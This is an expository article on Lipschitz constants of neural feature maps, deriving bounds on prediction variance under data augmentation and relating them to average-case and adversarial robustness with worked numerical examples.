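# Lipschitz constraints on learned representations: bounding prediction variance under augmentation, and the evidence on robustness

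## Feature maps, linear predictors, augmentation and the Lipschitz constant

Machine-learning models that work on images, sound or text usually have two parts. The first, much larger part turns a raw input into a list of numbers called features. The second takes a weighted sum of those features to produce a prediction. A Lipschitz constraint on the first part requires the distance between the features of any two inputs to be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century German mathematician who used it to establish when a differential equation has only one solution. Deep-learning researchers became more interested in it after 2013, when very accurate image classifiers were found to change their predictions after alterations too small for a person to see. A model that cannot turn small differences between inputs into large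 differences between features should make steadier predictions under both deliberate alterations and ordinary ones, such as noise, a slight rotation or a different crop. Determining how much steadier requires both mathematics and measurement.

### A classifier in two parts

An example is a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its input x is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as 150,528 numbers. The feature map φ, also called the representation or encoder, is a deep network that turns x into a vector φ(x) of, say, 512 features. The linear predictor w, or linear head, consists of 512 weights, and the score is the weighted sum w·φ(x). A positive score means cat, a negative score means dog, and the margin is the score's distance from zero. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and score, and the margin is the gap between the highest score and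 the next.

Working through 150,528 numbers by hand is impractical, so this example uses a smaller version of the same classifier, with two-pixel photographs. Brightness is measured from mid-grey, so a negative value is darker than mid-grey. The feature map multiplies the first pixel by 3 and the second by 4, so φ(x) = Ax, where A has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). The weights are w = (1, −1). The photograph x = (1, 1) has the features (3, 4) and the score 3 − 4 = −1, so the classifier labels it a dog.

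### The Lipschitz constant, global and local

A feature map φ is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of φ. In the miniature, a change of 0.1 in the second pixel moves the features by 0.4, and no other change of that length moves them further, so L = 4. Other ways of measuring distance give other constants, and research on adversarial perturbations often uses the largest change in any single pixel instead.

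Features and scores can be Lipschitz, but the label cannot, because it jumps from dog to cat as the score passes zero. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier that ever changes its label is discontinuous and therefore not strictly Lipschitz. "Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier with Lipschitz scores.

The definition above is global because it covers every pair of inputs, including pairs that no camera would produce. The local Lipschitz constant is defined the same way, but only over inputs in a neighbourhood of one point, and it can be much smaller. Suppose a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, follows the matrix A in the miniature. Around the photograph (1, 1), the ReLU has no effect and the local constant is 4. Around (−1, −1), both features remain zero, so the local constant is 0. The global constant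 is still 4. Some functions have local constants but no finite global one. For example, x² gets steeper without limit as x grows, but its constant between −1 and 1 is 2.

The Lipschitz constant can also be found from derivatives. The Jacobian of φ at a point is the matrix of derivatives of each feature with respect to each pixel, which describes how the features respond to very small changes there. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use the fact that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest factor by which any of these Jacobians can lengthen a vector. This requires the straight line between any two inputs to stay inside the domain, a condition that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, make explicit. For example, a function that equals 0 on one interval and 1 on another, and is undefined in between, has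 zero slope wherever it is defined, but its Lipschitz constant is not zero because its values on the two intervals differ.

ReLU networks have kinks, where no derivative exists. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that the equality still holds if one replaces the Jacobian at a kink with a generalised one, which consists of all the limits of Jacobians at nearby smooth points, together with their weighted averages. Software can return the wrong slope at a kink. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1, but the programming library PyTorch returns 2 at zero. Jordan and Dimakis also showed that almost every setting of a ReLU network's weights is free of such errors.

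### Spectral and Frobenius norms

The spectral norm of a matrix, which equals its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The Frobenius norm is a cruder measure, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the miniature's matrix A, with 3 and 4 on the diagonal, the spectral norm is 4 and the Frobenius norm is √(9 + 16) = 5.

The Frobenius norm is always at least as large as the spectral norm, because its square is the sum of the squares of all the singular values, while the spectral norm is only the largest singular value. The two are equal when a matrix has a single non-zero singular value, as with the 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 1 (both norms are 2). But they can be far apart. A rotation of a 512-dimensional vector preserves its length, so the rotation has spectral norm 1, but its Frobenius norm is √512, about 22.6. This difference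 matters in practice because weight decay, the most common penalty on a network's weights, shrinks the Frobenius norm, but the spectral norm determines the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer.

### The composition rule

A deep feature map is a chain of layers, and the Lipschitz constant of a chain is at most the product of the layers' constants:

Lip(φ) ≤ Lip(f₁) × Lip(f₂) × … × Lip(f_K).

If the first layer stretches a difference by at most L₁ and the second stretches the result by at most L₂, the two together stretch it by at most L₁L₂, and the same argument extends to any number of layers. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the spectral norm of W (the shift b cancels when we subtract two outputs), and the constant of a ReLU is 1. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on L for a plain network of linear layers and ReLUs. If every layer has a constant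 of at most 1, so does the whole network, and 1-Lipschitz networks are designed on this principle.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is easy to compute but often far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Let a second layer in the miniature multiply the first feature by 4 and the second by 3. Each layer has spectral norm 4, so the product is 16. But the two layers together multiply each pixel by exactly 12, so the true constant is 12. The product is too large because the two layers stretch different directions most. Scaman and Virmaux showed that the product is exact only if these directions line up at every layer, and argued that in practice they tend not to. The overestimate here is a factor of 4/3, and ten such factors multiplied together would inflate the bound almost eighteenfold.

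The same rule takes in the linear predictor. The score w·φ(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖w‖L, since w can turn a change in the features into a change in the score no larger than its own length allows. In the original one-layer miniature, ‖w‖L is √2 × 4, about 5.7. The score is 3 times the first pixel minus 4 times the second, so its true constant is the length of (3, −4), which is 5. (That this matches the Frobenius norm of A is an accident of the numbers.)

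### Augmented copies and the variance of a prediction

Data augmentation is the practice of training a model on randomly altered copies of its examples, such as rotated, cropped or noisy versions of a photograph. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, describe it with a distribution T(x) for each input x, which gives the probability of every altered copy t that x can become. Their average feature ψ(x) is the mean of φ(t) over those copies. The prediction variance under augmentation is then

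Var[w·φ(t)] = E[(w·φ(t) − w·ψ(x))²], with t drawn from T(x).

The photograph and the model are fixed, so the variance comes only from the random choice of copy. If the cat-and-dog classifier gives nearly the same score to every tilted or cropped copy of a photograph, the variance is close to zero.

Suppose T(x) adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each of the miniature's two pixels. The score then has variance 3² × 0.01 + 4² × 0.01 = 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5 around its mean of −1. Suppose instead that T(x) brightens or darkens both pixels by the same random amount, again with standard deviation 0.1. Each pixel varies as much as before, but most of the effect cancels in the score, and the score's variance falls to 0.01. A Lipschitz feature map bounds this variance in terms of L, the length of w and the spread of the copies, but the actual variance can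 be well below this bound because the bound ignores direction.

Much of the statistical literature on augmentation is about a different variance, that of an estimator across training sets. Retraining the cat-and-dog classifier on new photographs changes its weights, and therefore the score it gives any particular photograph. A classifier's scores could be unaffected by rotation and still depend heavily on which photographs were in its training set.

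*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) shows that the variance of any function f over the data splits into two parts when the transformations leave the distribution of the data unchanged, so that a rotated photograph is as likely as an upright one. The first part is the variance of f after averaging over all transformed versions of each input, and the second is the average variance of f among the versions of a single input. If f is the score of a fixed model, the second part is the prediction variance under augmentation, averaged over inputs. Chen and colleagues mainly apply the result to estimators, where f is the estimator and its input is a whole training set. Averaging over transformations removes the second part, so the estimator varies less from one training set to the next. If the distribution is only approximately unchanged, the averaging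 also introduces some bias.

Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022), in *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, dropped several of the usual assumptions and found that augmentation can make estimates more variable. For estimators that are linear in the contributions of individual data points, such as averages, augmentation reduces variance exactly when the transformations do not increase the variance of the data. Other estimators have no such guarantee, even if the data distribution is invariant, and in a simulation with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) augmentation increased the uncertainty. A Lipschitz constant controls a different variance, that of a finished model's score over copies of one photograph, so these results do not contradict a bound on it.

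### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Prediction variance is an average over randomly augmented copies of an input, whereas an adversary looks for the single worst alteration. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) formalised this difference in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They defined corruption robustness as a classifier's accuracy averaged over common corruptions, such as blur, fog or compression, ideally weighted by how often each occurs. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst perturbation within a small, fixed size limit. They also defined perturbation robustness, the probability that a small random change leaves the predicted class unchanged, whether or not that class is correct.

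This last quantity is the most closely related to prediction variance, but it also depends on the margin. In the small example with independent noise, the score is −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 2 per cent of noisy copies cross zero and are classified as cats. If the score were −10 with the same variance, practically none would be.

An adversary can change the label with a smaller perturbation than random noise typically needs. The score changes fastest along the direction (3, −4), at a rate of 5 per unit of distance, so a move of 0.2 in that direction brings it to zero and takes the pixels from (1, 1) to (1.12, 0.84). Darkening both pixels equally also changes the label eventually, but it requires a move of 1.41, about seven times as far.

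The gap between random and worst-case perturbations widens with more pixels. In d dimensions, a random direction has only about 1/√d of its length along the direction in which the score changes fastest, so random noise has to be about √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change the label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this up to constant factors for linear classifiers and extended it to nonlinear ones whose decision boundaries are not too curved. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers, √d is about 388. They also considered an adversary confined to a randomly chosen subspace. With only 1 per cent of the dimensions, the adversary needs a perturbation just ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible.

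Good behaviour under noise is therefore weak evidence of safety against an adversary. Conversely, a guarantee against every perturbation shorter than 0.2 covers noise shorter than 0.2 but may not cover fog, which can move the pixels much further.

Some researchers want measures between the two extremes. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, object that worst-case robustness is binary, since a misclassified point either exists nearby or does not. They propose measuring the fraction of nearby points that receive a consistent prediction. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that training against the worst case is too conservative, and its probabilistic robustness requires stability under most perturbations instead of all.

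The usual measure of worst-case performance is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation up to a stated size. It can rarely be computed exactly. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound because it counts only the inputs for which there is a proof. Empirical robust accuracy counts the inputs that withstood the strongest attacks tried, which makes it an upper bound, since a better attack might still succeed.

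### The origin in adversarial examples

Battista Biggio and colleagues had already shown that small, deliberate changes to an input could evade support vector machines and neural networks. Independently, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and called the altered inputs adversarial examples. To help explain it, they treated the network as a chain of operators, bounded how much each layer of AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, could amplify a difference between two inputs, and multiplied the bounds. According to Scaman and Virmaux, this was the first published upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network. The bound was large, so it did not rule out an invisible change in the pixels growing, layer by layer, into a decisive change in the score.

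Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large upper bound on the Lipschitz constant does not prove that adversarial examples exist, since the true constant may be much smaller and the most damaging direction may not matter for any real photograph. A small bound rules them out if the margins are large enough, which is the reason for trying to make the constant small.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the main cause was that networks behave too much like linear functions. Early explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting. The linear explanation fits fairly well with the one based on Lipschitz constants, because a linear score can have a large Lipschitz constant simply by having many inputs. With 150,528 weights of 0.01 each, the constant is about 3.9, and changing every pixel by 0.001 in the harmful direction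 moves the score by 1.5.

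## How a Lipschitz feature map bounds the variance of predictions

A Lipschitz constant limits the effect of any change to an input, including the random changes that produce T(x). The resulting bound on prediction variance has a four-line proof and holds for any augmentation whose copies have finite variance. Because the bound is so general, it can be very loose. For Gaussian noise on a small colour image, it is about three thousand times larger than necessary, and a different inequality removes this excess.

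### The exact variance

The covariance matrix Σ of the features over T(x) has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. It determines the prediction variance exactly:

Var[w·φ(t)] = wᵀΣw.

The score differs from its mean by w·(φ(t) − ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is the average feature vector. The square of this difference is wᵀ(φ(t) − ψ(x))(φ(t) − ψ(x))ᵀw, and the matrix between wᵀ and w averages to Σ over all copies.

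In the two-pixel example, the diagonal entries of Σ are 0.09 and 0.16 for both kinds of noise. The off-diagonal entries are both 0 for independent noise and both 0.12 for a common shift in brightness. With w = (1, −1), the formula gives the same variances as before, 0.25 for independent noise and 0.01 for the common shift.

The expression wᵀΣw also appears as a penalty on the weights in the theory of training on augmented data. Dao and colleagues derive it as an approximation for smooth losses, and Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, derive it exactly for squared error. If every eigenvalue of Σ lies between a and b, the variance lies between a‖w‖² and b‖w‖². Finding Σ requires running the network on many copies of the photograph, but with a Lipschitz constant, one can bound the variance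 from the spread of the pixels alone.

### The trace bound

Let t and t′ be two copies drawn independently from T(x). The variance of any quantity is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws of it, because the difference has mean zero and twice the variance. Therefore

Var[w·φ(t)] = ½ E[(w·(φ(t) − φ(t′)))²]

≤ ½ ‖w‖² E‖φ(t) − φ(t′)‖²

≤ ½ ‖w‖² L² E‖t − t′‖²

= ‖w‖² L² tr Cov(t).

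The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a weighted sum of features is at most the length of the weight vector times the length of the feature vector. The third line uses the Lipschitz property of φ. The last line applies the half-difference rule again, to each pixel. The trace, tr Cov(t), is the sum of the diagonal entries of the copies' covariance matrix, which are the pixels' variances.

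With a single pixel and a single output, this reduces to the standard fact that a function with Lipschitz constant S turns an input variance of σ² into an output variance of at most S²σ². *Gradient-based Stochastic Optimization of Utility-based Shortfall Risk* (2025) proves this case, also using an independent copy of the random variable.

A slightly shorter proof compares each copy with the average copy, but the average of many rotated photographs is a blur that T(x) never produces. If we compare pairs of copies instead, L only has to hold between copies of the same photograph, and this restricted constant can be much smaller than the global one.

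In the miniature example, ‖w‖² is 2, L² is 16 and the trace is 0.02 for both kinds of noise, so the bound is 0.64. The true variances are 0.25 for independent noise and 0.01 for a common shift in brightness. The Cauchy–Schwarz step raises both to 0.5, and the Lipschitz step raises them to 0.64. Most of the slack in the brightness case therefore comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which ignores that the direction of w cancels most of the change in the features.

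The bound is exact only if every pair of copies differs in score by ‖w‖L times the distance between them. This requires all the copies to lie on one straight line in pixel space, because among any three scores the largest difference is the sum of the other two, and distances between points add up this way only when the points are on a line.

Neither ‖w‖ nor L means much without the other. Multiplying all the features by 10 and dividing the weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes L ten times as large. *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026) makes the same observation for predictors that need not be linear, and adds that rescaling the features while keeping the predictor's Lipschitz bound fixed can change which predictors are allowed. A small L therefore doesn't make a network's predictions steadier if the weights on top of it are unconstrained.

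Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, also use the half-difference rule. They train a representation so that the squared distance between the features of an image and those of its augmented copies is at most ρ. Two images similar enough for their augmented copies to overlap must then also have similar features. Mitrovic and colleagues use the Lipschitz property to limit the feature distance between the remaining pairs, and conclude that a small enough ρ makes the features vary less across images than the images themselves do. For copies of a single image, such a constraint bounds the prediction variance by ‖w‖²ρ without using pixel distances. The guarantee covers only images that satisfy the constraint, and training cannot ensure that new images will.

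### Several outputs

A classifier with K classes has K weight vectors, which form the rows of a matrix W. The four-line proof still works for the whole vector of scores, with the spectral norm ‖W‖ in place of ‖w‖:

Var[w₁·φ(t)] + … + Var[w_K·φ(t)] ≤ ‖W‖² L² tr Cov(t).

Adding up a separate bound for each of the K scores would give the squared Frobenius norm of W instead, which can be K times as large. For example, if ten weight vectors have length 2 and are at right angles to each other, the squared Frobenius norm is 40 and the squared spectral norm is 4.

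The predicted label depends on the gaps between scores. The gap between classes j and k is (wⱼ − wₖ)·φ(t). Since wⱼ − wₖ has norm at most √2 ‖W‖, the variance of the gap is at most 2‖W‖²L² tr Cov(t).

The same √2 appears in guarantees against an adversary. Tsuzuku and colleagues showed in 2018 that if the margin is M and the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation shorter than M/(√2 L) changes the label. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) restate this result in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*.

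### A sharper bound for Gaussian noise

A Lipschitz constant limits the length of the score's gradient, the vector of its slopes with respect to the pixels. If the constant is 1 and the slope in one pixel is 1, the slopes in all the others must be zero at that point. The score therefore cannot be as steep as possible in every pixel at once, but the trace bound allows for that case.

For Gaussian noise, the Poincaré inequality makes use of this limit. If the noise is independent across pixels with standard deviation σ, then any smooth function h satisfies

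Var[h(t)] ≤ σ² E‖∇h(t)‖².

The gradient of w·φ has norm at most ‖w‖L, so the variance of the score is at most ‖w‖²L²σ². The trace bound for the same noise is d times as large, where d is the number of pixel values. Delattre and colleagues apply the inequality to neural classifiers. It holds even when these classifiers have kinks, because their gradients exist almost everywhere.

The proof bounds the variance one pixel at a time. A smooth function of a single Gaussian variable has variance at most σ² times its mean squared slope. For a function of many independent variables, the variance is at most the sum, over the variables, of the average variance from varying that variable alone. Summing over the pixels gives σ² times the mean of the summed squared slopes, which is the right-hand side above. *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* (Power, 2026) describes the general rule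 that the bound for a product of independent components is no worse than the bound for its worst component, however many there are.

Noise that is correlated between pixels is independent noise that has passed through a linear map. If the noise has covariance matrix C, the map stretches distances by at most √λmax(C), where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. The composition rule then gives, for any Gaussian T(x),

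Var[w·φ(t)] ≤ ‖w‖² L² λmax(Cov(t)).

The largest eigenvalue is the variance of the copies in the direction where they vary most. The trace is the sum of the variances in all directions.

Image pipelines usually clip noisy pixels to the valid range between black and white, so the copies are not exactly Gaussian. Clipping never moves two pictures further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and the bound still holds with the eigenvalue of the noise before clipping. This is an instance of what Power calls Lipschitz transport, where passing a distribution through a map with Lipschitz constant M multiplies the constant in the Poincaré inequality by at most M².

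A linear score whose gradient points along the top eigenvector attains the Gaussian bound, so the bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the score. The bound may still be loose for a particular network, because the Poincaré inequality involves the average squared slope over the noisy copies, and a network can be steep in places that the noise rarely reaches.

This matters to Delattre and colleagues because they work on randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of an input. Lower variance reduces the number of copies required. They use the Lipschitz bound to explain why smoother classifiers give more reliable averages, but do not use it to compute the guarantee. The exact constant is NP-hard to compute for common networks, and the bound can overestimate the variance, so they measure the variance on the sampled copies instead.

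### When the largest eigenvalue is not enough

A variance bound that uses the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix does not hold for every augmentation. For example, T(x) might pick one of the d pixels of x uniformly at random and raise or lower it by √d with equal probability. The pixels of T(x) are then uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the covariance matrix is the identity, with trace d and largest eigenvalue 1.

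Now let the score be the distance from t to the nearest of the d negative points. The distance to a fixed set of points always has Lipschitz constant 1. The score is 0 at every negative point. From a positive point √d·eᵢ, the nearest negative points are those that alter a different pixel, at a distance of √(2d). The score is therefore 0 or √(2d) with equal probability, and its variance is d/2. With d = 3072, the variance is 1536, whereas the eigenvalue formula would give 1. The trace bound, 3072, is only twice the variance.

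Testing only linear scores would miss the problem, because every linear score with Lipschitz constant 1 has variance exactly 1 under this distribution. The problem can also arise when the points are not isolated. Adding a little Gaussian noise to each point barely changes the variance and produces a mixture of well-separated Gaussians, which Power gives as a typical case where such inequalities fail. An augmentation pipeline that picks one of many unrelated edits at random may produce copies with roughly this kind of distribution.

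Independence between pixels is not sufficient either. Suppose each of 3072 pixel values is +1 or −1 with equal probability, as in black-and-white static. The covariance matrix is again the identity. Let the score be the distance to the nearest picture in which at most half of the values are +1. If a picture has k too many values of +1, that distance is 2√k, and k is typically of the order of √d. The variance of the score is about 0.46√d, or 25, still far above 1.

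A sufficient condition is that T(x) has a log-concave density, meaning the density's logarithm is concave. Such a density cannot have separate clumps. Gaussian noise, exponentially distributed noise, and uniform noise on a box or any other convex set all meet this condition. In 1995 Ravi Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits conjectured that for all log-concave distributions the largest eigenvalue is enough, up to a constant that does not depend on the dimension.

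Li and Zadik (2026) recount the progress since then in *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation*. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits proved a bound that grew in proportion to the dimension, which is in order of magnitude no better than the trace bound. Later mathematicians reduced the growth to the square root of the dimension, then to the logarithm of the dimension, and then to the square root of that logarithm. In October 2026 three papers eliminated the growth entirely. One of them, *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* by Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), credits ChatGPT with most of its proofs and mathematical ideas.

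For a numerical bound one needs the constant. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, proved that 25 is large enough, and wrote that they had not fully optimised it. So for any log-concave T(x),

Var[w·φ(t)] ≤ 25 ‖w‖² L² λmax(Cov(t)).

Some kinds of noise have much smaller constants. For noise that is independent and uniform in each pixel, the constant is 12/π², or about 1.22, by a sharp one-dimensional inequality that Bizeul and colleagues cite from Payne and Weinberger. For independent exponential noise, Power reports a constant of 4. Rotations, crops and many other common augmentations do not generally meet the log-concavity condition, so the trace bound remains the safe choice for them.

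### A worked example

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3072 pixel values. Suppose each value receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that ‖w‖ = 2 and L = 1. The trace of the covariance matrix is 3072 × 0.01 = 30.72, so the trace bound is 4 × 30.72 = 122.88. The largest eigenvalue is 0.01, so the Gaussian bound is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The trace bound therefore limits the standard deviation of the score to about 11.1, while the Gaussian bound limits it to 0.2.

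If the augmentation is instead a random change in brightness, it adds the same Gaussian amount, with standard deviation 0.1, to all 3072 values. Each value varies as much as before, so the trace is still 30.72. But all the copies now lie on one line, so the largest eigenvalue is also 30.72, and both bounds equal 122.88.

A simple classifier reaches this figure. Its only feature is the sum of the pixel values divided by √3072, which has Lipschitz constant 1, and the weight on that feature is 2. A brightness change of s changes the score by 2√3072 × s, or about 111s, so the variance is 122.88. Under independent noise, its variance is only 0.04 because the random changes to different pixels mostly cancel in the sum.

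The trace bound is therefore the best possible given only ‖w‖, L and the total variance of the pixels. How close a trained classifier comes to it under a brightness change depends on how much of its gradient lies in the brightness direction, which has to be measured.

### From variance to changed labels

A variance matters to a user mainly if it is large enough to change the answer. Suppose the mean score over the noisy copies is 1, so that the average prediction is cat, and a copy counts as a dog if its score is zero or less. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of this from the mean m and the variance V alone:

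P(score ≤ 0) ≤ V / (V + m²).

To prove this, let D be the amount by which the score falls below its mean. If D is at least m, then (D + u)² is at least (m + u)² for any positive u. The mean of (D + u)² is V + u², so the probability that D is at least m is at most (V + u²)/(m + u)². Choosing u = V/m minimizes this ratio and gives the formula.

The table applies the formula to the 32-by-32 picture with m = 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel value, and no correlation between pixels.

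| What one assumes about the noise | Bound on the variance | Bound on the share of changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its covariance | 122.88 | 99.2% |
| Log-concave | 1.00 | 50% |
| Independent and uniform in each pixel | 0.049 | 4.6% |
| Gaussian | 0.04 | 3.8% |

A limit of 99.2 per cent is useless, and the general log-concave constant of 25 is too large to help much at this noise level. The 3.8 per cent limit is informative but pessimistic, because Cantelli's inequality must hold for every distribution with the given mean and variance. For example, a score that is 0 with probability 1/26 and 1.04 otherwise has mean 1 and variance 0.04, and it reaches the limit exactly.

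A Lipschitz score under Gaussian noise cannot behave like this. Its probability of falling far below the mean shrinks at least as fast as a Gaussian's, a property known as Gaussian concentration, which Morisset and colleagues take as a standing assumption about their data:

P(score ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−m² / (2‖w‖²L²σ²)).

Here the exponent is −1/0.08 = −12.5, so the probability is at most about 4 in a million. This bound could not be much tighter, because a linear score with the full variance of 0.04 would change sign on about 3 copies in ten million. The improvement from 3.8 per cent comes entirely from knowing the shape of the distribution, since the variance bound is the same.

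Some kinds of noise have a good variance bound but heavier tails. The usual way to prove Gaussian concentration is with the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which is stronger than the Poincaré inequality and controls entropy instead of variance. Power shows that exponential noise satisfies the Poincaré inequality but not the logarithmic Sobolev inequality. For log-concave noise in general, the probability of a large deviation falls exponentially in its size, whereas for Gaussian noise it falls exponentially in the square of its size.

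Log-concave noise gives better bounds if its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's in any direction. Li and Zadik proved a logarithmic Sobolev inequality for such noise with a constant that grows as the fourth root of the dimension, a root of about 7.4 for 3072 values. Gaussian-style limits on changed labels therefore extend to this class of noise, but with an exponent smaller by a factor of that order. In parallel work released on October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the optimal version, in which the constant would not grow with the dimension and the exponent would shrink only by a fixed factor.

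All of these limits depend on the ratio of the variance to the squared mean score. Halving w divides the variance by four but also halves the mean score, so the same copies change their label. A smaller ‖w‖L makes labels steadier only if the scores do not shrink with it.

### The worst perturbation of the same length

The noise in the example has a typical length of √30.72, or about 5.5, across the whole picture. A perturbation of this length can change the score by at most ‖w‖L times as much, or about 11.1. Random noise of the same length typically moves the score by at most about 0.2, so the worst direction changes it √3072, or about 55, times as much. Fawzi and colleagues proved this gap between random and adversarial perturbations for linear classifiers.

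The trace bound also allows a standard deviation of 11.1, because it equals the variance that results when every copy is the worst possible perturbation of its length. In the brightness example, every copy is a worst case for a classifier that reacts as strongly as it can to brightness. With a mean score of 1, this classifier would change its label on about 46 per cent of the copies.

A classifier can withstand nearly all random noise of length 5.5 and still fail under an adversarial perturbation just longer than 0.5. If the clean score is 1, the Lipschitz constant guarantees that no perturbation shorter than 1/(‖w‖L) = 0.5 changes the label. A longer perturbation may change it, and if the score is linear with the maximum slope of 2, a longer perturbation in the worst direction will.

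### The mean prediction and the correct answer

Variance measures spread around the mean prediction, which can be far from the prediction on the clean photograph. One example is pixel masking that keeps each pixel with probability 0.9 and otherwise sets it to zero, a special case of the salt-and-pepper noise that Morisset and colleagues analyse. In the miniature example, the mean score moves from −1 to −0.9, and the variance is 0.09 × (3² + 4²) = 2.25, which does not include the shift in the mean. Morisset and colleagues deliberately allow augmentations whose average augmented copy differs from the original, because earlier theory had often excluded them.

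The mean score can shift even if the noise is centred on the original photograph. In the 32-by-32 example, let the single feature be the distance from t to the clean picture x, minus 5, with a weight of 2. The clean picture scores −10, so the classifier labels it a dog. The noisy copies are all about 5.54 away from x, so their scores are close to 1.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The classifier therefore labels almost every noisy copy a cat, even though the variance of the scores is about 0.02, which is within the Gaussian bound.

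A bound on the total change from the clean score has to include the shift in the mean:

E[(w·φ(t) − w·φ(x))²] = Var[w·φ(t)] + (w·ψ(x) − w·φ(x))² ≤ ‖w‖² L² E‖t − x‖².

For noise centred on x, the right-hand side is again the trace bound, which is 122.88 in the example. The distance-based classifier attains this bound exactly, even though its variance is about six thousand times smaller. The Gaussian improvement applies to the spread of the noisy predictions, not to the distance between their mean and the clean prediction. Anyone who relies on it has to check separately that the mean noisy score has the same sign as the clean score, for instance by averaging the score over a sample of noisy copies.

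None of these quantities involves the true label. For example, a classifier that gives every photograph a score of −1, the label for dogs, misclassifies every cat, but its predictions have zero variance and no shift in their mean under any augmentation.

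## How the bound depends on the distance between augmented copies

The trace bound measures the spread of augmented copies by adding up the variances of their pixels. This works well for noise, which changes every pixel a little, but poorly for shifts, crops and rotations. These move edges and textures across the pixel grid, and a pixel can jump from black to white as an edge passes over it. A change that a person would barely notice can therefore move an image farther in pixel space than heavy noise does.

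### Stripes shifted by one pixel

Suppose a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels has columns that alternate between black (0) and white (1). Shifting it sideways by one pixel, with a new column continuing the pattern at the edge, turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 1,024 values change by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the shifted copy and the original is √1024 = 32. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel instead gives a distance of only about 3.2.

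No two pictures of this size are more than 32 apart, so the shifted copy is as far from the original as a picture can be. A uniform grey picture is only 16 away. A guarantee against every perturbation of length 32 would cover all possible pictures, so only a classifier that gives them all the same label could satisfy it. Certified radii in practice are far smaller. Brau and colleagues show an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs, for which a 1-Lipschitz network's label is guaranteed not to change within a distance of about 0.24.

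The variance bound is also large for a one-pixel shift. Suppose T(x) shifts the stripes by one pixel with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Each pixel then has variance 1/4, so the trace of the covariance is 256. With ‖w‖L = 1, the bound on the score's standard deviation is 16, compared with 0.1 under the Gaussian noise. A linear score whose weight vector points from one copy to the other has a standard deviation of exactly 16, so no sharper inequality is possible.

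Stripes are an extreme case. If the brightness rises and falls smoothly only once across the picture, the same shift moves the picture by about 2.2 in pixel space. Most photographs lie between these cases, and those with fine textures such as grass or cloth move furthest. Rotations have a similar effect, because turning the picture by 5 degrees shifts the middle of each edge by about 1.4 pixels, though it hardly moves the centre. A small L in pixel space therefore guarantees little about shifts, crops or rotations of detailed pictures, although a particular network may still handle them well.

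### The same bound with another distance

Nothing in the Lipschitz condition requires Euclidean distance between pixels. Brau and colleagues state it for any distance on the inputs and any distance on the outputs. If d is some other distance between copies, and L_d is the Lipschitz constant of φ with respect to d, the proof of the trace bound gives

Var[w·φ(t)] ≤ ½ ‖w‖² L_d² E[d(t, t′)²].

Choosing a distance in which the copies are close makes the last factor small, but φ remains the same function, so L_d may grow to compensate. For example, if d is the distance between the features themselves, L_d is 1 by definition, but computing the bound requires running the network on the copies, which the Lipschitz constant was supposed to avoid. A useful distance has to make the augmentations small and also let someone establish L_d without defining d from the features.

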